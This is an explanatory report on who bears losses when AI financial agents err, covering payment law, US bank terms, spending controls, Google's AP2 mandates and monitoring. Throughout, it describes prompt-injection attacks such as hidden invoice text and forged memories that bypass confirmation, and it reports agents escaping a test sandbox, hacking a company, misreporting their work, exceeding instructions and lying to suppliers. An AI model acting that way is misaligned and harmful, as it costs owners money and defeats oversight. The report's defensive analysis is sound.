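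The usual limits on customers' liability have an exception. If a customer gives someone an "access device", such as a card or a password, the customer is fully liable for any transfers that person makes, even unwanted ones, until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. A speaker quoted in *AI in banking*, an article from the banking software company Backbase, compares this to giving a friend a card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla, the bank does not have to pay for it. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for large American banks, argues that the limits may not apply to agents for this reason (CBA).

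Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* points out that it is unclear whether an agent counts as a "person" under the exception for customers who give their password to someone else. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that runs it is an organisation. A customer who gives a password to a company's online agent has arguably given it to that company, so the exception would apply. It would not apply if the customer runs OpenClaw on a laptop at home, because the customer has not given the password to anyone else.

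The laptop owner might still lose, because the bank could treat the agent as a tool and argue that the owner initiated the transfer, much as if the owner had mistyped an account number. The owner's best answer is that the fraudster initiated it by planting the text that caused it. That description is reasonable, but the fraudster never had the password or contacted the bank, so it is hard to predict what a court would decide.

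Commentators disagree about whether banks bear the loss when an AI agent gets a transaction wrong. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may be taking on this risk without realising it. *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion piece in American Banker, suggests that banks may not be liable. Both could be right about different agents, since liability may depend on details such as whose computer the agent runs on.

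### When software makes the contract

Even if the bank refunds a payment, the customer may still owe the merchant money. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted in some form, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. If an agent orders ten televisions instead of one, the buyer can't escape the contract just by saying that the software placed the order.

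The Act also lets people undo some errors. Someone who accidentally orders ten televisions from an automated shop may be able to cancel if the shop gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they report it promptly. But this protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software, and it seems not to apply when the buyer's own agent makes the error. The Act dates from 1999, when lawmakers were probably not thinking about software that shops for people.

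By the same reasoning, if the firm in the invoice fraud really owed its supplier £900, sending that money to a fraudster does not pay the debt. The firm has to pay again, so unless it recovers the first payment, it spends £1,800 to settle a £900 bill.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's courts had to decide whether an exchange could reverse trades that two programs had made at an absurd price. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on an exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices, and there were hardly any offers left on the exchange. B2C2's program then offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, a price its programmer had set for this situation and about 250 times the market price. Quoine's software was closing out the positions of customers who had borrowed too much, and it bought at that price on their behalf. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2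 sued.

A contract can be void if one side knew that the other was making a basic mistake. Programs made the trades on both sides, so the Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the code. He had not expected these trades or set out to exploit anybody's error. In 2020, the court held by a majority that the contracts were valid and that Quoine should not have reversed the trades. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any trader who saw the price would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

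The majority's approach works for a program that always does the same thing with the same inputs, because the programmer's intentions explain what it does. It works badly for language models, because no one at an AI company decides that an agent should accept a certain price, and the owner may have given the agent only one vague sentence of instructions. A court would have to choose whose knowledge matters, or adopt something closer to Mance's test and ask what a reasonable person would have thought of the deal.

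*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, is a simpler case. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to give him the reduced fare. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot told people, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

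Neither decision binds a British or American court, and the Canadian one came from a small-claims tribunal. But both make it difficult for a business to deny responsibility for the actions of software it uses. That rule protected Moffatt from a company that had chosen the chatbot and could have tested it. It could be much harsher on households, since someone who downloads a shopping agent cannot test it thoroughly.

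### The European Union

The EU's existing payment rules use the same test of consent as the UK's, which comes from an EU directive, so the question of consent in the invoice dispute would look similar in the EU. The question of a refund would look different, because the EU has no general refund scheme for people who are tricked into paying. Under new payment rules that EU negotiators agreed on in November 2025, banks would have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, but the fraudster in the invoice dispute posed as a supplier. Even so, banking.vision's *AI-Driven Payment Fraud* (2026) predicts that the new rules will make fraud checks matter much more for a bank's own liability.

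The EU has also made it easier to claim against software makers. Its Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not pure economic loss, such as money disappearing from an account. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

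Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2026) warns that, without further reform, responsibility in the UK and the EU will tend to fall on users and payment firms instead of on the companies that design the agents. British consumers can claim against a trader whose AI service performs badly, but the usual remedies are to repeat the service or reduce its price. Someone whose agent has lost £5,000 might therefore get back only a £10 subscription fee.

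### What American banks did in autumn 2026

American banks acted before lawmakers or courts had settled these questions. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal bank regulators had left AI agents out of their guidance throughout the year, while a group of state attorneys general asked Congress in September to move in the opposite direction. Meta launched Muse that same month, which made it seem likely that millions of people would want to connect an agent to their bank.

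In October, the banks began to restrict agents' access to accounts. JPMorgan Chase said on its results call that it would block outside agents from client accounts until it had built its own tools to protect customers. On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that agents authorised. It also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, and worried that customers could not trace what an agent had moved. Citi said that outside agents could not log in or make transactions, though customers could still give some companies read-only access. Albu adds that regulators privately welcomed these restrictions.

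On 22 October, the news site Axios reported that unvetted agents were already accessing customer accounts at major American banks. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) quoted unnamed sources who said customers had usually given the agents their logins, against most banks' rules. In some cases, agents had phoned call centres or appeared to do things their users had not asked for. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

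The report does not show how common any of this was, or whether anyone lost money. Many of the banks also could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. This makes the more alarming accounts hard to interpret, because an agent that seems to be acting alone may be following an instruction the bank never saw. It also makes a ban hard to enforce.

In November, PNC and Citizens joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in changing their terms, and Citi followed in the third week of the month with terms that hold customers responsible even if their AI agent is hacked, as 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November.

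Citi warns customers not to use outside agents. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, and it has no duty to investigate even if the agent acted against the customer's instructions. If the login leaks from the agent to somebody else, Citi will treat that person's transactions as authorised too. None of this applies to AI tools that Citi provides.

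Similarly, under Wells Fargo's new terms, instructions from an agent are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The bank's *Online Access Agreement* from May 2026 already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". The new terms extend that rule to software, which, unlike a spouse or bookkeeper, cannot be sued or prosecuted for stealing.

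These terms probably protect banks less than they appear to. The American law behind Regulation E does not let consumers sign away their rights under it, so a bank's terms cannot turn an unauthorised transfer into an authorised one. If the customer gave an agent the password, the exception for access devices may still support the bank. The clause on leaked logins seems much weaker, because the customer did not give the password to a thief who stole it from an AI company, and carelessness does not increase a customer's liability under Regulation E. Citi makes an exception for "applicable law" when it discusses agents' errors, but not in the sentence about leaks.

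Small firms have no such protection, so the terms could affect them more than they affect households. Even a customer with a good case may struggle to bring it. Wells Fargo's agreement requires private arbitration for most disputes and rules out class actions, and few people would go through arbitration over $900.

PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California began examining in December whether major banks' terms unfairly shift liability to customers who give agents access. The state had not announced a conclusion by 8 December. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the dispute to reach the courts.

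### Security or self-interest?

The banks' stated reasons are fairly convincing on their own. An attacker who manipulates an agent that has the customer's password could empty the account, and it would be odd for a bank to accept unlimited responsibility for software it did not choose and cannot inspect.

The banks also have a lot of money at stake, because agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* describes similar competition in the past, when an account from the brokerage Merrill Lynch drew more than $200 billion of cheap deposits out of banks within five years, until Congress let banks offer competing accounts in 1982. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several of the banks tightening their terms are building their own AI assistants.

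A bank may block agents for security or to keep deposits, and its treatment of a low-risk agent can help show which. Suppose an agent identifies itself, can move money only between accounts in its owner's name, and comes from a company that has agreed to cover its errors. The security argument for blocking it is weak, but it could still move the customer's savings to a competitor. A bank that kept blocking it would probably be protecting its deposits.

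British banks have less freedom to make this choice. Under regulation 69, *Access to payment accounts for payment initiation services*, they have duties towards customers who pay through an authorised outside company, and they need a good reason to treat those payments differently from those customers make directly. The company must have a licence and use a secure connection instead of the customer's password, so the regulation gives no right of access to an unlicensed agent that a customer has downloaded. Still, it shows that a country can open bank accounts to outside software without leaving customers to bear every loss.

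### Where the loss should fall

The lawyer Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that person then has a reason to prevent it. To apply this to the invoice fraud, suppose 10,000 small firms use the same agent and hidden text costs 50 of them £900 each in a year. The total loss is £45,000, an average of £4.50 per firm.

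Each firm could protect itself by phoning suppliers whenever their bank details changed. If that took £20 of staff time a year, it would cost far more than the £4.50 it could save. The agent's maker could instead add a rule that holds any payment to new bank details. If the rule cost £15,000 a year and stopped 40 of the 50 frauds, it would save the firms £36,000. The rule is worth having, but a maker that bears none of the losses would spend £15,000 and save nothing.

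Competition might persuade the maker to add the rule anyway, if customers could tell which agents were safe, but they mostly can't.

Who should bear a loss depends on who can pay for it, as well as who could have prevented it cheaply. Volunteers who write a free framework could never compensate everyone who lost money by misusing it, and might stop publishing it if they had to. The table compares the four possible ways to allocate the loss.

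| Who bears it | What they can prevent | Can they pay? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Vague mandates, large balances, agents left unwatched | Small losses only | Banks and makers have less reason to improve |
| Bank | Transfers to suspicious accounts, but not bad choices by the agent | Yes, by spreading the cost over all customers | Careful customers pay for careless ones, and banks have more reason to block agents |
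| Agent's maker | Weak resistance to tricks, bad tools, poor memory | Large companies can; volunteers can't | Fewer free or experimental agents |
| Merchant | Misleading pages, duplicate orders | Usually, for ordinary purchases; fraudsters disappear | Honest shops pay for other people's bad software |

Making the customer bear all losses is the simplest rule, and it can be fair if the possible loss is small and obvious. The brokerage Robinhood makes users accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", XOOMAR reports, but it keeps the agent's money in a separate account with hard spending limits and an off switch. A user who puts $200 in that account knows they can lose at most $200, provided the agent cannot borrow. Under Citi's terms, the customer's entire balance could be at risk.

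The history of cash machines is a reason to be wary of freeing banks from all liability. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank generally had to refund it or prove them wrong, while British banks could often insist that their machines did not make mistakes. The security researcher Ross Anderson found that British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. He thought they had become careless because they could dismiss complaints. American banks in 2026 are asking for something like the old British position, although the faulty system is now an AI agent that belongs to someone else.

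That difference is a reason to split the loss according to what went wrong. If an agent stays within its mandate but buys a lamp the customer dislikes, the customer should pay for it. If the agent breaks its mandate or follows planted text, the bank could refund a household or very small firm up to some limit, then recover the money from the agent's maker. British law already uses this arrangement when a customer pays through an outside company. The bank first refunds an unauthorised payment, and the outside company compensates the bank if the company was at fault.

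The arrangement would raise the price of agents, because makers would have to buy insurance or set money aside. It would not work for software with no company behind it, so a bank might reasonably refuse such an agent access or make its owner accept the risk up to a fixed amount. It also requires proof of what the customer allowed, such as a signed record of the mandate. Without that, a customer who regretted buying the lamp could claim that the agent had exceeded its instructions, and the bank could not tell whether this was true.

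## Spending limits, approvals and other controls

Rules about who bears a loss matter less when the loss is small. An owner can keep losses small by limiting how much an agent can spend, whom it can pay, and how long it can act before a person checks. How well a limit works depends largely on what enforces it.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never spend more than £50", is text that the model processes along with everything else it reads, so other text can override it. If the limit is instead set in the bank's or wallet's software, the model can request a payment, but a separate program refuses any amount over £50. Text on a web page might lead the model to act as if its limit were £5,000, but the program would still apply the £50 limit.

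In the attacks on ElizaOS, a forged memory bypassed a prompt that required the user's confirmation. If the wallet itself had required a signature from the owner's phone, the forged memory would still have affected the model's output, but no money would have been transferred.

Limits enforced outside the agent can still fail if the agent can edit them or reach the money another way, such as with the owner's bank password. The program enforcing the limits also needs data that an attacker can't falsify. A rule that allows payment only for delivered goods is useless if the agent itself reports the deliveries. A very capable agent might also break out of the software around it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).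 Limits are therefore safer at a bank or card issuer than on the computer where the agent runs.

### Caps, payees, delays and credentials

A bank, card issuer or wallet can cap each payment. Because software can make a thousand small payments, the owner also needs a cumulative cap over a day or a month. The most the owner can lose is then roughly

largest loss = cap per period × periods before somebody notices,

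or the whole balance if that is smaller. An agent with a cap of £100 a day can lose £700 if its owner checks once a week, and £100 if the owner checks every day.

A daily spending cap that resets at midnight lets an agent spend two days' allowance within minutes, so a rolling 24-hour cap is safer. The cap also has to include payments that have not settled yet, or an agent could exceed it by sending 50 payments before any of them settles. Caps protect busy accounts less well. A small firm whose agent makes 20 payments of £400 a day needs a daily cap of at least £8,000, which would not stop a fault that misdirected all 20 payments.

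A list of approved payees would have helped more in the invoice fraud RUSI describes. If the firm's bank had accepted payments only to account numbers already on a list, the firm would have kept its £900, because the hidden text gave a new number. The agent must not be able to add to the list, or attackers will ask it to add their account first. A list does not stop an agent from paying a genuine supplier twice. It can also allow many more payees than it appears to, since a household that approves an online marketplace approves every seller on it. A short list also prevents a shopping agent from buying from a better shop that its owner has never heard of.

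A delay is most useful when nobody can reverse the payment. A smart contract can hold money for a day after the agent asks for it. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to four business days. An hour's wait might have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, but only if Nik Pash had received an alert and read it. An hour is too long for many routine purchases, so one compromise is to delay only large payments and first payments to new payees.

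A card issuer can also give the agent a single-use number, like those Muse gets from Link, or one that works only at one shop and up to a set amount. These limits address a risk PYMNTS reported from a November banking conference, that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. With a single-purchase number, theft or an agent's mistake can cost the owner only the price of that purchase. If the agent can request new numbers without limit, the owner still needs a cap on the total.

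### Who signs what in Google's protocol

These limits don't record what the owner wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to do so with digital signatures, which use private and public keys, as blockchain payments do. If even one character of a signed document changes, the signature check fails.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the user's consent into two linked documents. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate covers the payment for it. If the user is present, buying the running shoes works roughly as follows:

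1. The agent fills a basket. The shop replies with the items and the total, and signs its reply.
2. The user looks at the basket and signs both mandates.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details, and to the card network if there is one. They check it and return a credential for the payment.
4. The agent gives the credential and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the basket matches the one it created, then starts the payment.
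5. A receipt for the order and a receipt for the payment complete the record.

UCP, a broader shopping protocol that can carry these mandates, requires the buyer-side signature to cover the shop's signature, so neither side can change the basket afterwards without invalidating the signed record.

A financial agent buys things while its owner is away, so the owner signs "open" mandates in advance. According to the payments company Eco, these set constraints, such as allowed shops and acceptable items, instead of listing a finished basket. In an earlier version of AP2, PayPal says, the conditions could include a budget, product categories and timing. The shoe buyer might sign a mandate to buy one pair of running shoes from any of three shops, for less than £90, before Friday.

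### What the record proves in a dispute

A signed mandate would settle some disputes quickly. If the shop charged £95, the mandate would show that the limit was £90. If the agent bought from a fourth shop, the mandate would show that the user had allowed only three. If the user denied ordering any shoes, the shop could produce the user's signature. *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* adds that responsibility stays with the user, the shop and the card issuer, not the agent.

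The mandate would also help the invoice firm, whose claim was weaker because its bank had never seen the limits the firm gave the agent. A bank that receives a payment mandate can compare the payment with the customer's terms before sending the money. According to PayPal, the card issuer can also see from the mandate that an agent is involved and whether a human was present.

The signature on an AP2 mandate proves that someone with the key signed certain words. It does not prove that the user read them, that the phone was in the user's hands at the time, or that the purchase was wise. A mandate for shoes in the wrong size could still be valid. The claim in AP2's documentation that "non-repudiable proof of intent" answers the problem of agents' errors and hallucinations is therefore too strong.

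The record also does not show why the agent chose one product over another. In the *Whispers of Wealth* tests, attackers changed the agent's choice while every signature stayed valid. A valid mandate could even hurt the user in such a case, because it is good evidence that the payment was authorised. Users who sign broad mandates, which are more convenient, would take on most of this risk.

AP2 is also new, and Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. According to FARIGATE, a small verification project, the protocol has since been contributed to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. This may help it spread.

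### Checking an agent's identity

Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese technology company Ant Digital Technologies, told a forum in September 2026 that banks need to ask, "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon). One way to answer these questions is for the agent's maker to register a public key. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the bank or shop checks the signature against the register. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are developing a "know your agent" framework through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

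Identity checks keep out impostors, help victims of bad payments find out which company to complain to, and let banks treat agents differently from people. Mao and colleagues describe a draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, that would combine identity checks with spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's permission.

A manipulated agent can still pass an identity check, because it is the same agent. The check also provides little information about what the agent relies on. Gong points out that an agent may depend on one company's model, another's data and a third's wallet, and that each of these companies may have its own suppliers. An agent that logs in with its owner's password avoids the check.

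### Monitoring and the stop switch

Monitoring can catch problems that fixed limits miss, such as a sudden run of payments to one supplier. It can't rely on the agent's own reports alone, as OpenAI learned from the model that took someone else's tokens. The Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a guide for financial firms, suggests logging the agent's intermediate steps and looking for access its task does not require, such as queries to unrelated customer records.

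According to the draft, people cannot watch agents in real time once there are many of them, and other AI systems may have to do it. In Anthropic's experience, the manager Seymour Cash shared Claudius's blind spots, which suggests using a different model for the monitor, or ordinary software where that is enough.

A stop switch should cancel the agent's credentials at the bank or wallet provider, because a faulty agent may not respond to a message telling it to stop. If the agent has passed parts of its task to other agents, the switch has to cancel their credentials too.

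Stopping an agent can also cause losses. Suppose a trading agent has borrowed money to buy shares and was due to sell them within the hour. Shutting it down leaves the owner with the shares and the debt while the price moves. The Financial Stability Board's draft therefore describes a range of switches, from complete shutdown to a gradual handover in which people take over the agent's work.

### Risk-tiered oversight and approval fatigue

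Human approval can catch errors that fixed rules miss, such as paying a plausible invoice for work nobody did. The bank or wallet enforces approval by requiring a second credential, which only a person holds, for any payment above a threshold. The threshold should apply to the total paid to each payee over a week or so. Otherwise an agent can avoid a £1,000 threshold by splitting a £3,000 payment into four, either because a fraudster told it to or because that finishes the task sooner.

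Under risk-tiered oversight, people check transactions more closely when a mistake could do more harm. A firm might let its agent pay known suppliers up to £200 and review a sample afterwards, require one person's approval for larger sums or new payees, and require two people's approval for anything irreversible. Benson Wong of JPMorgan Private Bank told the forum where Bian spoke that a wrong answer from an agent is embarrassing, but a faulty agentic workflow has "vastly scaled impacts".

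Human approval may be a weak control because people approve routine requests without reading them, and there is good evidence for this from other fields. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant, but people learn to ignore alerts when many of them are irrelevant.

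Attackers can exploit this fatigue. In September 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password kept sending login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. Stephen T, an individual respondent to the Financial Stability Board's draft, warns that criminals could flood reviewers with harmless-looking agent requests to train them to approve without thinking.

Even careful reviewers can approve the wrong transaction if their screen shows false details. In February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer. Hackers had tampered with the wallet's web interface, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion. An approval screen should therefore take the payee and amount from the payment system, not from the agent's summary.

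None of these people were approving an AI agent's payments, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the baggage experiment suggests that sending reviewers only the riskiest requests could also make them more alert, besides saving time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a month and two of them are bad. A reviewer who spends a minute on each needs nearly 17 hours, and only one request in 500 is bad. If a rule picks out the 50 riskiest requests and these include both bad ones, the review takes 50 minutes and one request in 25 is bad. Nobody would review a fraudulent request that looked ordinary, however, so the firm should also check a random sample of the requests the rule doesn't pick.

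The Financial Stability Board's draft lists as a common misconception the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating anyone who approves everything. But a high approval rate is hard to interpret, because if 998 of 1,000 requests are fine, a perfect reviewer and an inattentive one will both approve nearly all of them. A firm could tell them apart by adding a few fake bad requests and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

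### What each control can do

The table sets each control against mistakes, manipulation, misconduct for profit and market-wide effects.

| Control | What enforces it | Mistakes | Manipulation | Misconduct | Market-wide effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps | Bank, card issuer or wallet | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Very little | Very little |
| Approved payees | Bank or wallet | Stop payments to strangers, not double payments | Stop most redirected payments | Very little | None |
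| Delay before settlement | Bank or smart contract | Helps if someone checks | Helps if someone checks | Very little | May slow a rush |
| Human approval above a threshold | A second credential held by a person | Catches some large or odd payments | Helps unless the screen is false | Helps if the reviewer asks how the deal came about | Slows agents, but people panic too |
| Single-purchase credential | Card issuer or network | Blocks a second charge | Limits theft | None | None |
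| Signed mandate | Shop and payment companies | Blocks purchases outside its terms | Blocks altered orders, not manipulated choices | Provides some evidence | None |
| Identity check | Bank, shop or network | Shows whose agent it was | Stops impostors | Helps victims find the owner | Could help regulators count agents |
| Monitoring and stop switch | Bank, wallet provider or owner | Shorten the fault | Shorten the attack | Help only if someone monitors messages and prices | Help at one firm; risky if every agent stops at once |

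The misconduct column shows weak protection because most of these controls apply to money leaving the account. A vending agent that lies to a supplier or joins a cartel brings money in, and its payments stay within its limits. Someone has to read its emails or test its pricing to detect the misconduct.

Caps on individual agents do little to reduce the harm when many agents make the same trade at once. Suppose 10,000 people each let an agent sell up to £5,000 of a fund per day, a sensible limit for somebody with savings. If all the agents sell the full amount on the same day, they sell £50 million. If every £10 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price will fall by about 5% before anyone reacts.

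The cap would have to be £1,000 per agent to keep the fall to 1%. With 100,000 agents it would have to be £100, too little to be of much use. No owner or bank knows how many agents there are, so nobody could choose the right number. Limits can even make agents act alike. If a popular agent comes with a default rule to sell any fund that has lost 5%, thousands of agents will sell together.

A company that runs many agents can see their combined orders and spread them over several hours. But the orders may come through dozens of companies, each of which sees only its own share. Stephen T makes a similar point about money laundering by agents, which may look low-risk to each bank even if the total is not low-risk. Exchanges also have circuit breakers for trading that other controls miss.

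### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published its draft guide on 10 June 2026 and asked for comments by 22 July. The draft sets out 12 practices for financial firms that use any kind of AI.

The first four practices apply to the whole firm. Its board should match AI use to the firm's strategy and appetite for risk, make clear who is accountable, manage and document AI risks, and adapt as the technology changes. Practices 5 to 10 cover a particular use of AI from start to finish. The firm should assess the risks, choose a suitable system, keep its data accurate and secure, understand how it reaches its outputs, test its performance, and have people oversee it. The last two practices cover cyber security and outside suppliers.

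Practice 10, on human oversight, covers agents that handle money in the most detail. Firms could require approval from one or two people for transactions above a certain value. They could deny agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment, and record every agent transaction. They could also give each agent its own identifier, list actions it may never take, and have staff try to persuade it to break its limits. In a stricter example from the draft, a firm bars its agent from all financial transactions until the firm has done more testing.

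The final report came out on 15 October 2026, as planned. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026) lists the same 12 topics and describes added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. It also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems and one agent tried to delete data files.

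The Express Tribune reports that the final version tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls for closer oversight of riskier uses. The Board dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", saying that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change seems sensible, because a new employee who received an email with hidden instructions to pay a stranger would probably ask somebody about it, and managers who think of an agent as staff may expect it to do the same.

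The practices are voluntary, and most of the firms they address were already cautious. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 55% of UK financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. Nothing in the guide binds a household with a shopping agent or a hobbyist who gives OpenClaw a wallet. The draft also identifies correlated behaviour as a danger and recommends that firms manage their dependence on a few AI suppliers, but each firm can manage only its own dependence, so a bank's agents could sell the same shares as other firms' agents even if the bank followed all 12 practices.

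## How these harms rank against other near-term AI harms

Time and money spent making financial agents safer could go to other problems, such as phone scams, cyberattacks on hospitals, or dependence on chatbots. Choosing between them means ranking the harms, and people who agree on all the facts can still rank them differently.

### Seven criteria

Present scale is how much harm happens now, and growth is how quickly that is changing. The worst plausible case needs separate attention because a harm that is usually small could occasionally be enormous. Reversibility is how much of the damage can be undone. Who suffers the harm also matters, since a £500 loss that annoys one household can leave another unable to pay its rent.

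The other two criteria are how much others already do to prevent the harm and how much extra effort would achieve. An extra person usually adds less to a crowded field, and some problems are much easier to reduce than others, so spending the next £1 million on a very serious harm can still be a poor use of the money.

These criteria often conflict. Ordinary scams cost people billions today, but banks and police forces already work hard to stop them. AI agents have not yet caused a market crash, but a bad one could do more damage than years of scams, and few people outside central banks are trying to prevent one.

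### What the loss figures count

There seems to be no official total for losses by financial agents. Two of the best-known cases are Lobstar Wilde's gift of tokens, worth about $441,000 on paper, and the attack on the trading agent AIXBT, which cost about $100,000. Together they come to about $541,000, or roughly $140,000 if the gift is valued at what the recipient got for the tokens. The true total must be higher, because small losses, such as a duplicate payment of £50, are unlikely to reach the press.

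AI-assisted fraud, in which a criminal uses AI to deceive someone, is a separate harm. A grandmother who sends money to a caller using a clone of her grandson's voice is a victim of AI-assisted fraud, but no AI agent held her money. If a firm's AI agent pays a false invoice, the loss counts as a financial-agent harm, even if the fraudster wrote the invoice without AI.

| Harm | Latest figure | What it counts | What it misses |
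|---|---|---|---|
| Losses by financial agents | About $541,000 | Two well-known cases, at paper value | Unpublicised losses and bad purchases |
| AI-assisted fraud and other crime, US | $893 million in 2025 | Complaints to the FBI that mention AI | Victims who didn't complain or didn't notice the AI |
| AI-assisted fraud, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | £9.6 million in 2025–26 | Reports in which the victim named AI | The same |
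| AI-assisted cyberattacks, US | About $6 million in 2025, included in the $893 million | Complaints about hacking and similar crimes that mention AI | Most of the cost of an attack |
| Harm to users' mental health | No total | | |

The American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual count of internet crime complaints. According to PPC Land, it was the first edition to report AI separately, and all reported losses for the year totaled $20.9 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of that, or about 4%. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses and often used AI-generated videos of celebrities or AI-written conversations with thousands of victims at once. People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI complaints but suffered 39% of the AI-related losses, an average of about $112,000 each.

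In Britain, the number of reports to the fraud reporting service Report Fraud that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud rose almost fivefold, from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, according to the City of London Police. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The police give the increase in reports as 395%, but RUSI quotes a figure of 370% from Report Fraud's annual assessment, which the police published. The two percentages may count slightly different sets of reports.

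Some of that growth may reflect greater awareness, because a report counts only if the victim recognises that AI was involved. Reports naming AI are also still probably well under 1% of the total, since more than 180,000 victims of fraud and cybercrime received an outcome to their reports in the first half of 2026 alone.

Americans reported about 70 times as much in AI losses as people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, far more than the difference in population can explain. The FBI counts complaints with "AI-related information", which might include a scam that only advertised a fake AI trading robot. But its count also misses victims who never suspected AI. The FBI points out that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is likely, though some of those scammers presumably didn't use AI.

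Estimates of unreported crime are less reliable than they appear. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that online scams and crimes truly cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, and that AI-enabled fraud added another $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that the federation multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor. If so, the $6.3 billion is not independent evidence about AI, and it is probably already included in the $148.2 billion.

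INTERPOL's estimate of $442 billion in global losses, reported by Zawya, covers all financial fraud, with or without AI. INTERPOL also estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, and warns that AI agents can plan and run a whole fraud campaign. Criminals would use such an agent to deceive people, so the victims' losses belong under AI-assisted fraud.

### Harms that the money figures miss

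The FBI's total for AI-assisted cyberattacks is almost certainly far too low. It covers 144 complaints about ransomware, malware, data breaches, botnets and stolen phone numbers. The FBI recorded no losses from the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI. Its ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, wages and repairs, so a hospital that cancelled a week of operations but paid no ransom could appear as a loss of zero. Hacking victims also rarely see how the attacker worked, so they are less likely to notice the use of AI than victims of voice cloning, who heard the fake voice.

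The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The experts were unsure whether AI had increased the overall scale of attacks, but their evidence predates December 2025, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

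Mental health harms have no comparable monetary total. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness. Some people have developed delusions or taken their own lives after long conversations with chatbots, though investigations into those cases were continuing. If one in 1,000 of 20 million users came to serious harm, that would be 20,000 people. It is hard to establish whether the apps cause these harms, because lonely people may be more likely to download them.

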